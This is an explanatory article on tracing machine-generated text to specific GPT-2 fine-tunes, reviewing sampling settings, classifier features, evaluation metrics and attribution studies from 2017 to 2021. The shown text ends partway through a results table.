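# How well text can be traced to one of many GPT-2 fine-tunes, compared with human attribution

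## What it means to attribute machine-written text

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text from the text itself. For more than a century the candidates were people, and scholars counted words and word lengths to settle who had written a disputed work. The candidates now include language models, the programs behind chatbots and other text generators. Anyone with a copy of a language model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts of their choosing, so one model can become many that each write a little differently. Two studies from 2021 tested how reliably a classifier can trace a passage to one fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and they reached different results.

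Practical interest in attribution comes mostly from concern about misuse. People who find large amounts of spam or disinformation would like to know which model produced it, and *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (2023) lists tracing a text's origin among the possible remedies. Attribution could also help a developer show that someone is using its model in breach of the licence. This is close to the legal and intellectual-property uses that Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) give for the field in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*.

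### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. To produce text, a computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product with one factor per token:

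$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In an example from *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), a model assigns probabilities to the next word after "The Sun is": 0.45 for "shining", 0.30 for "bright", 0.15 for "hot", 0.001 for "rises" and 0.099 for all other words combined.

Drawing tokens directly from this list is called pure sampling, and it tends to produce incoherent text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the tail of the list, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together likely enough that a bad one is eventually drawn. Users therefore often adjust the probabilities before drawing.

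Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. In the example, k = 2 leaves "shining" at 0.60 and "bright" at 0.40. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities total at least p. At p = 0.8 it also keeps "hot", since "shining" and "bright" total only 0.75 before rescaling, and the three words are at 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 after rescaling. Temperature keeps every token but raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales, so a temperature t below 1 favours the most probable tokens. At t = 0.5, "shining" goes from 1.5 times as likely as "bright" to 2.25 times.

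These sampling settings leave marks on the text. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier on word and word-pair counts to separate the output of the largest GPT-2 from ordinary web pages. It was right 74% of the time on pure samples and 93% on samples with k = 40, though the same model had produced both. Two sources that differ only in their sampling settings could therefore look like the work of two authors, and an attribution experiment that lets the settings vary between sources may be measuring differences in settings rather than in models.

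### GPT-2 and what fine-tuning does to it

OpenAI made GPT-2 public on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. Training a model of this kind means adjusting its parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its probabilities, until it predicts the next token of real text well. Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's training corpus, WebText, by following links on the discussion site Reddit (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They kept only links with at least 3 "karma", a score that reflects other users' votes, and removed all Wikipedia pages, which left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. This first round of training on broad text is called pre-training, and it produces a base model.

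GPT-2 is four base models, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI released them one at a time between February and November 2019, smallest first, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. Older papers list the two smallest as 117 million and 345 million, figures that OpenAI later attributed to an error.

Fine-tuning continues the same training after pre-training, on a smaller and narrower set of texts, and the resulting copy of the model is called a fine-tune. This changes the copy's parameters and therefore its probabilities. A copy trained on product reviews, for example, will give "stars" a higher probability after "five" than the original does. Fine-tuning can also change much more than vocabulary. OpenAI reported that its partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study terrorism and extremism, had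 fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and obtained models that could generate propaganda for each ideology.

A fine-tune normally keeps its parent's architecture and vocabulary, and much of what the parent learned from the web. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the model's page on a popular site for sharing AI models, warns that the original's biases will affect every fine-tuned version. Solaiman and colleagues used GPT-2 to detect its own output, flagging a text as machine-written when the model gave it a high enough total probability, and were right in 83% to 85% of cases. When they fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged, accuracy fell to 76%. The fine-tune had moved away from its parent, but the parent could still be used to detect its output with accuracy far above chance.

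### Three tasks

*Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild* (Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq, 2021), a study of 108 GPT-2 models fine-tuned on subreddits (Reddit's topical forums), splits the problem of tracing a text into three questions: whether a person or a machine wrote it, which base model it comes from if a machine wrote it, and which fine-tune wrote it if people have fine-tuned that base model many times. The first question is usually called detection. Attribution here means choosing among several candidate sources, whether base models or fine-tunes.

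Detection has two possible answers. Attribution to a base model has only a few more, because pre-training is expensive and few organisations publish the resulting models. The earlier studies that Diwan and colleagues reviewed had four, five and eight candidates. The number of fine-tunes has no such limit, because fine-tuning is cheap and each choice of training texts, training length and settings gives another model. *Attribution and Obfuscation of Neural Text Authorship* (Uchendu, Le and Lee, 2023) reports about 8,300 variants of text-generating models on Hugging Face in February 2023, and the site's page for the smallest GPT-2 shows some ten million downloads in one month. Even if most of those are repeat downloads by automated programs, nobody could list all the fine-tunes made from them.

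Huang and colleagues point out that models with similar architectures or overlapping training data have similar styles, which makes them harder to tell apart. Fine-tunes of one base model share an architecture and nearly all their training data. However, the texts used for fine-tuning can still make a model easy to identify. A classifier can distinguish a model fine-tuned on recipes from one fine-tuned on court rulings by topic alone. The difficulty of attributing text to a fine-tune therefore depends heavily on how different the fine-tuning texts were, and a high score may reflect subject matter more than style.

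### Two meanings of "human attribution"

The phrase "human attribution" can refer to software's ability to name the human author of a text or to human readers' ability to name the source of a text.

Using software to identify human authors is an older and larger field than tracing text to language models, and it provides a baseline for the machine results. If a classifier can pick one person out of a hundred more easily than one fine-tune out of a hundred, people's writing is more distinctive than the fine-tunes' output. A separate question is whether human readers notice the differences that a classifier uses. Most experiments with human readers ask them only whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. Those experiments test detection, so readers' failures in them are not evidence of how well software can tell a hundred journalists apart.

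### What a classifier looks at

A classifier learns from labelled examples, here texts whose source the researchers already know, and then assigns each candidate a probability of having written a new text. The regularities in a model's output that make this possible are called its fingerprint. Researchers must first convert the text into numbers, called features, and the studies of GPT-2 fine-tunes use four kinds.

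Stylometric features are counts like those scholars used to study human authors. Writeprints is a standard set of them. The version Diwan and colleagues used has 220 features, including average word length, the share of digits and capitals, the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of", and the rate of misspellings. It also counts some particular words and phrases, so the features partly reflect a text's subject. Its advantage is that a person can see from the numbers why the classifier decided as it did.

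GLTR features come from a tool that Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, made for detection. A reference language model reads the text, and at each word the tool records three things: the probability that the model gave to the word, the word's rank in the model's list, and the entropy of the prediction, which is

$$-\sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{preceding text}) \, \log P(w \mid \text{preceding text})$$

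Entropy is low where the model gives nearly all the probability to a few words and high where it spreads the probability over many. In the example above, "hot" would have a probability of 0.15 and a rank of 3. The tool relies on the observation that generators mostly draw from the top of the list and people often do not. With GPT-2 as the reference, Gehrmann and colleagues found words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often in human text as in generated text. This difference helps separate people from machines, but two fine-tunes with the same sampling settings both draw from the top, so there is less reason to expect these features to distinguish them.

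Fixed word vectors represent each word as a list of numbers, computed from how often words occur together in a large corpus, so that words with related meanings get similar lists. Diwan and colleagues used one such set, GloVe, with 100 numbers per word. A word's list doesn't change with context, so "bank" gets the same list beside "river" as beside "loan". The vectors carry a lot of information about a text's topic but rather little about its sentence structure.

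An encoder such as RoBERTa is a language model that uses the context on both sides of each word and can turn a whole passage into a single list of numbers, 768 of them in Diwan and colleagues' set-up. Researchers fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples until passages from different sources get clearly different lists. These experiments therefore fine-tune two kinds of model, the generators to write like some body of text and the encoder to tell the generators apart. The encoder needs sample texts from every candidate. Its 768 numbers have no plain meaning, so it is hard to tell whether it has learned style, subject or some accident of how the researchers collected the texts.

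### How to read the scores

Suppose that four fine-tunes of GPT-2, trained on recipes, court rulings, football reports and poems, each produce 25 texts, and a classifier assigns a source to each of the 100 texts.

| True source | Named "recipes" | Named "rulings" | Named "football" | Named "poems" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 20 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Rulings | 3 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Football | 7 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
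| Poems | 10 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier gets right. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 60, so accuracy is 60%. Random guessing among n equally frequent sources would have an accuracy of 1/n, called the chance level, which is 25% here. With 108 sources, the chance level would be below 1%, and 60% accuracy would be much harder to achieve.

Top-k accuracy counts an attribution as correct if the true source is among the classifier's k best guesses. If a classifier gets 40 of 100 texts wrong on its first guess, but the true source is its second guess for 25 of those, its top-2 accuracy is 85%. The accuracy of random guessing also rises, to k/n for n sources, or 50% for two guesses among four sources.

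Recall and precision describe one source at a time. Recall is the share of a source's texts that the classifier assigns to it, which for recipes is 20 of 25, or 80%. Precision is the share of the texts assigned to a source that really came from it. The classifier answered "recipes" 40 times and was right 20 times, a precision of 50%, so it gives that answer too often. For rulings, recall is 72% and precision is 90%. Macro recall and macro precision are the plain averages over the sources, here 60% and 62.5%. Macro recall equals accuracy when every source has the same number of texts. When the numbers are unequal, a classifier can reach a high accuracy by doing well on the largest source alone, but its macro recall will be low. Some studies combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which for recipes is about 62%.

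A classifier may also decline to answer. Diwan and colleagues decided when it should do so with the gap statistic, the difference between its highest and second-highest probabilities. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a text with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 would get no answer, because its gap is only 0.05. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 texts right when it answers for all of them, and that under this rule it answers for only 50 and gets 45 right. Its precision rises from 60% to 90%, while its recall falls from 60% to 45%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, though someone about to make a public accusation would presumably accept it.

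All these figures assume a closed set, in which the true source is always among the candidates. In an open set, it may not be. If a fifth fine-tune, trained on travel guides, had written the text, the classifier above would still divide all its probability among the four candidates, and any source it named would be wrong. A threshold on the gap helps when the unfamiliar text produces a near tie, but it might not produce one, since a travel guide's pages on local food might closely resemble recipes. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, observe that most work on attributing machine text assumes a closed set, while practical cases are often open. The assumption is especially hard to defend for fine-tunes, since anyone can make one in private and never publish it.

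## The first attempts to tell text generators apart, 2017 to 2021

### Models trained on single authors

Two years before GPT-2, in *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution*, Manjavacas, De Gussem and colleagues (2017) trained small language models, each on the works of one author, and tested whether a standard attribution program would assign the output to that author. They used 18 Latin church writers from a collection that runs from the 3rd century to the 13th. They chose Latin because they expected it to be hard to attribute. The church writers used a formal literary language far from their mother tongues, and they quoted the same Bible and earlier theologians.

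Manjavacas and colleagues split each author's documents into two halves and trained two models on the first half. One was an n-gram model, essentially a table of how often each character follows each short string of characters. The other was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the text and can therefore pick up grammar that spans a whole clause. Each model generated 20 documents of 5,000 words. The classifier was a linear support vector machine that used the frequencies of strings of two to four characters. It gives each frequency a weight for each author and picks the author with the highest weighted total.

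Trained on the second half of the real texts, the classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on the real first half, 0.84 on the n-gram models' output and 0.72 on the neural models' output. Chance for 18 authors is below 6%. The n-gram text was as easy to attribute as the real text, which is unsurprising because the classifier counted short strings of characters and an n-gram model reproduces those counts. The neural models' Latin had better grammar but was harder to attribute.

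A classifier trained on generated text and tested on the real second half scored 0.71 with n-gram text and 0.64 with neural text, compared with 0.83 when trained on real text. Adding the neural text to the real training text raised the score from 0.83 to 0.87, while adding the n-gram text lowered it slightly. The neural models had apparently learned something about each author that the n-gram models could not.

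A narrow body of training text can therefore leave a recognisable mark on a model. But each of these models was trained from scratch on one author, whereas fine-tunes of GPT-2 share nearly all their training data. Character strings also capture vocabulary, and therefore subject matter. Manjavacas and colleagues did not see this as a problem. Their slides defined style as whatever textual properties an algorithm can use to identify the right author.

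### Detectors tested on fine-tuned GPT-2

The 2019 tests on fine-tuned GPT-2 examined whether detectors could recognize its output as machine-generated. OpenAI was deciding whether to release the larger models, and a detector that failed on fine-tunes would offer little protection.

OpenAI's notes on detection, by Clark, Radford and Wu, contain three measurements, including the fall to 76% that Solaiman and colleagues reported for a fine-tune on Amazon reviews. All three measurements used the largest GPT-2 as the generator, and chance accuracy is 50%.

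| Detector | Sampling | Original GPT-2 | Fine-tune on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair counts | Top-k, k = 40 | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-2's own probabilities | Top-k, k = 40 | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-2's own probabilities | Pure | about 76% | 63.2% |

The detector based on word counts lost the most, 22 points. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that to length, because reviews are shorter than web pages and short texts are harder to classify. The other 11 points or so presumably come from the change in the writing. OpenAI published the generated reviews so that other researchers could work on the problem.

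Solaiman and colleagues also built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, which was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. Its accuracy depended on how the training text was sampled. A version trained on that model's top-k samples was 99% accurate on new top-k samples but 50% accurate on pure samples, no better than chance. A version trained on nucleus samples was 94% to 97% accurate on top-k, pure and nucleus samples.

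The researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested their four extremist fine-tunes with a different detector, which came with Grover, a news article generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They generated about 50 texts from each fine-tune, all starting with the same phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, and several dozen more without a prompt. Grover's detector did much worse on the fine-tunes than on the original GPT-2 and flagged only a small percentage of their texts, but it classified nearly all human text correctly. The researchers argued that such a detector could still be useful, because if it almost never flags human text, even one or two flags per hundred texts from the same account are suspicious. That works only if the false alarm rate is well below 1%, and their sample was too small to establish such a rate.

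They also grouped the generated texts by topic, to check that each model's output stayed consistent with its ideology. When they set the number of groups to four, the groups matched the four models fairly clearly. This was close to an attribution test on four fine-tunes of GPT-2, although they didn't intend it as one or calculate an accuracy. The groups matched the models because of vocabulary. One topic included "proletariat" and "bourgeoisie", another "crusader" and "mujahideen", and such words are enough to separate the models without considering style.

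In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), Adelani, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 3.6 million Amazon reviews and, separately, on 560,000 Yelp reviews. They tried Grover's detector, OpenAI's detector and a classifier built on GLTR features, and judged the results far from perfect. Solaiman and colleagues, summarising the study, gave its best accuracy as 97%, for Grover on Amazon reviews. That is hard to reconcile with Grover's poor results on the extremist texts, unless accuracy depends heavily on the fine-tuning texts.

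### Guessing a generator's settings

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, moved from detecting machine-generated text to telling its sources apart. They generated news articles with Grover, starting from about 90,000 real articles, and varied the sampling setting, how much of the real article Grover received as a prompt, and the model size, one at a time. They then tested how well five kinds of classifier could identify the configuration from the text. The table gives the best of the five for each task.

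| What the classifier had to guess | Options | Chance level | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 33% | 55% |
| Top-p | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 33% | 70% |
| Top-p | Five values, 0.75 to 0.95 | 20% | 60% |
| Top-k | 10, 20, 30 | 33% | 56% |
| Top-k | 10, 30, 50 | 33% | 64% |
| Top-k | Five values, 10 to 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Prompt length in tokens | 10, 50, 100 | 33% | 46% |
| Prompt length in tokens | 10, 20, 30 | 33% | 35% |
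| Prompt length in tokens | Five values, 10 to 50 | 20% | 24% |
| Model size | Base, Large, Mega | 33% | 44% |

Sampling settings were much easier to guess than model size, and settings far apart were easier to distinguish than settings close together. Oddly, the five-way guess at top-p was more accurate than the three-way guess at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, although it includes those three values. The lower values may be easier to tell apart, but top-k shows no similar pattern. The lowest accuracy, 35% for prompt length, is barely above chance. With about 27,000 test articles, the difference is probably not luck, but it is too small to identify a source.

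Word order hardly mattered. The simplest classifier, which averages the vectors of all the words in an article and so ignores their order, had a mean accuracy of 47.9% over the ten tasks. The best, a small transformer that can take order into account, reached 48.7%. Tay and colleagues concluded that the traces lie mostly in the choice of words. This makes sense for sampling settings, because a lower top-p leaves fewer improbable words in an article, which a classifier can detect without using word order. However, all five classifiers were very small and trained from scratch. A pre-trained encoder such as RoBERTa might have benefited more from word order.

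Tay and colleagues then added the human articles as one more source. The classifiers recognised these more than 90% of the time. In the task on model size, the best accuracy rose from 44% to 60%, even though chance fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the rise came from the human articles. Grover's variants remained about as hard to tell apart as before.

The overlap between variants helps explain the difference. Two copies of a model that sample at top-p 0.95 and 0.90 draw from nearly the same list of words, while a journalist doesn't draw from that list at all. The first copy picks a word outside the second's list for roughly one token in twenty, and the classifier can't identify those tokens. *OpenTuringBench* (2025), which *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) still used as a test, also reports that machine-written texts differ far less from each other than from human ones, though it and its successors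 use much newer models.

Tay and colleagues also mention model architecture in their abstract, but all ten tasks use Grover. They assumed that a classifier able to separate sizes of Grover would easily separate Grover from GPT-2. They also suggested that tracing text to a particular generator would be relatively easy, because small changes in sampling were so noticeable in the text. Their results for model size are less encouraging. Two fine-tunes that share a size and a sampling setting differ only in what they learned from their fine-tuning texts.

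### Eight generators and a human source

Later in 2020, Uchendu, Le and colleagues ran a test with generators from different developers in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*. They took the headlines of 1,066 news articles, mostly on politics, and had eight generators write an article for each. The generators were GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, its predecessor GPT, Grover, CTRL, XLM, XLNet, PPLM and an English model from Facebook's research lab FAIR. The journalists' original articles were the ninth source.

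Uchendu and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, a classifier had to decide whether two texts came from the same source. The best F1 was 0.98 when half of the pairs shared a source and 0.79 when one in nine did. In the second, detectors had to distinguish generated text from text written by journalists. GPT-2 was the hardest generator to detect, with a mean F1 of 0.66 over eight detectors, though a RoBERTa detector trained further on text from these generators reached 0.98 on GPT-2.

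The third task was to attribute each text to one of the nine sources, where the chance level is 11%. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, did best, with a macro F1 of 0.90, against 0.86 for the best neural network and 0.83 for the best classifier on short word or character strings. The random forest used features such as readability, entropy and the share of words in various grammatical and psychological categories. The next table shows its score for each source alongside some averages for the texts.

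| Source | Words per text | Words per sentence | Articles ("a", "an", "the"), share of words | F1, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 432 | 16 | 8.0% | 0.81 |
| Grover | 357 | 16 | 8.7% | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | 199 | 13 | 11.9% | 0.79 |
| FAIR | 250 | 14 | 10.1% | 0.75 |
| GPT | 345 | 11 | 3.2% | 1.00 |
| PPLM | 229 | 17 | 2.6% | 0.99 |
| XLNet | 453 | 90 | 2.0% | 0.99 |
| CTRL | 530 | 16 | 1.5% | 1.00 |
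| XLM | 441 | 111 | 0.6% | 1.00 |

Simple features did well because the generators differed in simple ways. XLM and XLNet hardly ever ended a sentence, and the five generators that the random forest identified almost perfectly all used articles far less often than journalists do. Word count, articles and full stops were among the most useful features. Those five generators were almost never involved in an error, so most of the confusion must have been among the other four sources (the journalists, Grover, GPT-2 and FAIR), whose texts also read most like news.

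Some of this comes from the experimental set-up. Uchendu and colleagues asked every generator for 500 words, but how many it produced depended partly on the software around the model. To check whether topic alone could explain the scores, they tested a classifier that used 20 automatically extracted topics and strings of two or three words. Its F1 of 0.38 was well above chance but too low for topic to be the whole explanation. Several neural networks identified FAIR perfectly, and even one that merely adds up word vectors scored 0.99, so FAIR's vocabulary or formatting probably had some quirk that the random forest's features did not include.

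PPLM is the generator here most closely related to GPT-2. It is the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model with an addition that steers each step towards a list of words, in this case political ones. The random forest almost never mistook its text for anything else. Sharing a base model therefore did not make PPLM and GPT-2 hard to tell apart when PPLM generated its text so differently.

### Twenty sources, including several sizes of GPT-2

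*TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) enlarged this design to 20 sources and about 10,000 headlines. It added GPT-3 and now included several generators in more than one version: four sizes of GPT-2, a fifth GPT-2 entry that used other software, three sizes of Grover, and two versions each of XLNet, FAIR and PPLM.

To remove giveaways, they also deleted the word "CNN", which a few generators overused, along with immediate repetitions of a word and any word longer than 20 characters. The resulting dataset had 168,612 articles. They put all articles from the same headline in the same part of the data, so a classifier could not score by recognising a story from its training set.

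| Classifier | Accuracy (chance level 5%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, an older encoder of the same type | 80.8% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, retrained for attribution | 78.7% |
| Support vector machine on three-item strings | 73.0% |
| Random forest on word frequencies | 61.5% |
| Random forest on Writeprints features | 49.4% |

Fine-tuned encoders came first and stylometric features last, the reverse of the year before. The two results are not directly comparable because Writeprints is a different feature set from the one in the 2020 study, but the cleaning and the closely related sources probably both made the simple counts less effective. Articles from the four sizes of GPT-2 all averaged between 118 and 121 words. Earlier training on GPT-2 text again did not help OpenAI's detector. Human readers did little better than chance at telling the generated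 articles from journalists' work.

A year later, *Whodunit?* (2022) raised the best accuracy only to 82.5%. It also reports that the 20 sources differed in topic more than the bloggers in two collections of human writing did, even though every generator received the same headlines. Some of the weaker generators apparently strayed off topic, which may account for part of the accuracy on this benchmark.

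Uchendu and colleagues published no confusion matrix and no attribution scores for single sources, so their paper doesn't show how often the classifiers mistook one size of GPT-2 for another, but the overall accuracy sets some limits. The four sizes make up about 19% of the articles, so a classifier that guessed at random among them and was perfect on everything else would have an accuracy of about 85%. The best result, RoBERTa's 81.7%, is lower than that, so it is compatible with a complete failure to tell the sizes of GPT-2 apart. It is also compatible with moderate errors spread over all 20 sources. RoBERTa could not also have been guessing at random among the three sizes of Grover, because that would have brought its accuracy down to about 75%.

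The fifth GPT-2 entry had 344 million parameters by the benchmark's count, so it was probably the 355-million-parameter model run through different code. Its articles averaged 179 words, compared with 121 for the other version. In the benchmark's detection task, BERT separated its articles from human text with an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.65 for the other version. If the two were the same model, the software and its settings changed the text enough to make it look like a different author's.

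*GPT-who* (2023) offers indirect evidence on the different sizes of GPT-2. It measures how evenly the surprising words are spread through each text. On the TuringBench articles, models with the same architecture tended to have similar distributions of this measure. The sizes of GPT-2 were also trained on the same web pages, with no separate fine-tuning texts to distinguish them.

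## Four GPT-2 fine-tunes and their parent model, early 2021

The TuringBench scores don't show how well a classifier can separate closely related models. *Through the Looking Glass* (Munir, Batool and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a base model and four of its fine-tunes. The best classifier identified the base model behind a text with 93% accuracy when the test included a fine-tune it had never seen. It identified which of the four fine-tunes wrote a text with 57% accuracy. Chance is 25% in both cases.

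### The texts and the classifiers

The texts came from four base models: GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and BART. GPT and GPT-2 have nearly the same architecture and learned by continuing text from left to right, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about ten times as much data. XLNet learned to predict words in shuffled order, using context from both sides. BART learned to reconstruct documents after Lewis, Liu and colleagues (*BART*, 2019) had replaced stretches of text with blanks and shuffled the sentences. Munir and colleagues list BART's training data as 181 megabytes of Wikipedia articles, which must be a mistake, because Lewis and colleagues give 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text.

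Munir and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-2, producing one model for each of four subreddits. They chose subreddits that differed from each other: r/technology for its jargon, r/relationships for its personal pronouns, r/changemyview for its arguments and r/conspiracy for its hyperbole. They fine-tuned each model on between about 261,000 and 458,000 posts and comments. The paper doesn't specify which size of GPT-2 they used or how long they fine-tuned it.

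Munir and colleagues prompted the models for each text with a randomly selected submission to a subreddit. They trimmed the output so that it started with a capital letter and ended with punctuation, then sorted it by length into short (up to 40 words), medium (40 to 100) and long (over 100). Except in experiments on length or sampling, they used medium texts, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. They generated 10,000 texts for each of 35 combinations of model and settings, 350,000 in total.

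The researchers compared six classifiers. One was a decision tree, which sorted texts by a series of yes-or-no questions about their Writeprints features. Another was a convolutional network, which detected patterns in short runs of words using GloVe vectors. The other four used a language model, either XLNet or GPT-2, as the encoder, with its original parameters or after fine-tuning on the labelled examples.

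### Naming the base model

In the simplest test, all the texts came from the four base models without any fine-tuning.

| Classifier | Short texts | Medium texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on Writeprints | 82% | 86% | 93% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe | 68% | 73% | 83% |
| XLNet, original | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-2, original | 72% | 71% | 72% |
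| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 74% | 72% | 72% |

Fine-tuned XLNet did best at every text length. Four of the six classifiers improved steadily with longer texts, but the two GPT-2 classifiers did not. Munir and colleagues attribute their weakness to the fact that GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, which suits generation better than classification. That may be part of the reason, but oddly, fine-tuning on the labelled examples improved their scores by two points at most. A classifier that identified two of the sources perfectly and guessed between the other two would score 75%, close to what the GPT-2 classifiers scored, so there may have been a problem with their setup.

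The decision tree is the easiest of the six to inspect. Its most important features were spaces, the percentages of certain characters, and special characters. When Munir and colleagues removed the most important one, the frequency of white space, accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points. They concluded that base models have different writing styles. Elsewhere they write that there are no clear-cut stylometric differences between language models, which seems to conflict with the decision tree's score of 86%.

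"Style" may be the wrong word here, because differences in spacing and characters can come from formatting. The original GPT is an obvious example. According to Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT*, the software converts all input to lower case, so the sample texts in Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT 1* are in lower case, with stray spaces around the quotation marks. Neither capitalising the first letter of each text nor removing the count of spaces would hide this, because the other capitals would still be missing.

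XLNet and BART probably had giveaways too. In Uchendu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, XLNet averaged 90 words per sentence. Lewis and colleagues found that a plain language model beat BART at predicting long answers to open questions, and suggested that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output. A Reddit post only loosely constrains its continuation. Four generators this different should be easy to tell apart, though Munir and colleagues did not test how much of the accuracy came from such giveaways.

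### A fine-tune the classifier had never seen

The next test replaced the GPT-2 texts in the test set with texts from the r/changemyview fine-tune, but the correct answer was still "GPT-2". In one version, the classifier had trained on text from the original GPT-2. In the other, its training data included text from the r/relationships fine-tune.

| Classifier | Original GPT-2 in training and test | Original in training, fine-tune in test | Another fine-tune in training, fine-tune in test |
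|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on Writeprints | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe | 73% | 64% | 67% |
| XLNet, original | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 96% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-2, original | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 72% | 71% | 70% |

Munir and colleagues describe these losses as slight, but the percentages are averages over four sources, and only GPT-2 had changed. If a classifier did as well as before on GPT, XLNet and BART, its whole loss fell on the GPT-2 quarter of the texts, so a drop of 3 points overall is a drop of 12 points on those texts. Fine-tuned XLNet would then have recognised roughly 84% of the fine-tune's texts as GPT-2. The lowest possible figure is 72%, which assumes the classifier made no mistakes on the other three sources.

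So the best classifier could still recognise the parent, though less reliably than 93% suggests. By the same arithmetic, the decision tree's 8 points become 32, so it probably recognised little more than half of the fine-tune's texts. Munir and colleagues cite the decision tree's result as a sign that style identifies the parent, but if so, fine-tuning changed much of that style.

Fine-tuned XLNet scored 2 points lower when trained on text from a second fine-tune. Munir and colleagues describe adding this text to the original GPT-2's, but their table lists only the fine-tune, so it is unclear whether they added the text or used it as a replacement. If they replaced the original text, the classifier recognised one fine-tune as GPT-2 after training only on another, which would be direct evidence that the two have a lot in common.

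### Unknown sampling settings

Munir and colleagues also tested classifiers on text generated with different sampling settings from their training text. They used the r/changemyview fine-tune as the GPT-2 source in both training and test, and changed only its sampling settings. The other three sources were again GPT, XLNet and BART.

| Setting | In training | In test | Decision tree | XLNet, fine-tuned |
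|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | k = 20 | k = 160 | 76% | 95% |
| Top-p | p = 0.9 | p = 1.0 | 80% | 96% |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 1.0 | 60% | 77% |

Changing k or p cost fine-tuned XLNet almost nothing. The result for top-p agrees with what Solaiman and colleagues found for detection.

Temperature had a different effect. Overall accuracy was 77%. If the classifier was still right about 96% of the texts from the other three models, it recognised only about 20% of the GPT-2 texts, which is worse than guessing. The likely reason is that a temperature of 0.1 is extreme. It makes a word that was twice as likely as another 1,024 times as likely, so the model picks its top word nearly every time and tends to repeat itself. A classifier trained on such text could easily learn to identify GPT-2 by its repetition and then fail to recognise GPT-2 text generated at a normal temperature.

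The failure occurred between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and Munir and colleagues used 1.0 in all their other experiments. Their reason for setting the problem aside, that temperatures above 1 produce text too erratic to pass as human, therefore does not apply. They also conclude that the classifiers should withstand untested settings, which holds for k and p but not for temperature.

They also tested whether a classifier could guess the setting itself from the r/changemyview fine-tune's text.

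| Setting to guess | Options | Chance level | Best accuracy | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 1, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% | 53% | Decision tree |
| Top-p | Six values, 0.90 to 1.00 | 17% | 43% | Decision tree |
| Temperature | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 20% | 86% | XLNet, fine-tuned |

The top-k score is less impressive than it looks because one of the five settings should be easy to spot. At k = 1 the model always takes its most probable word, and a classifier that recognised only that setting and guessed among the other four would score 40%. The decision tree beat fine-tuned XLNet by 8 points for k and 18 points for p. Simple counts may be better at detecting a small increase in the share of unusual words or characters than an encoder that has learned to represent meaning.

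### Telling the four fine-tunes apart

In the last test, every text came from one of the four fine-tunes, and the classifier had training examples from each. The table shows the results alongside those for identifying the base model from medium texts.

| Classifier | Which of four base models | Which of four fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on Writeprints | 86% | 52% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe | 73% | 56% |
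| XLNet, original | 90% | 53% |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 96% | 57% |
| GPT-2, original | 71% | 29% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 72% | 29% |

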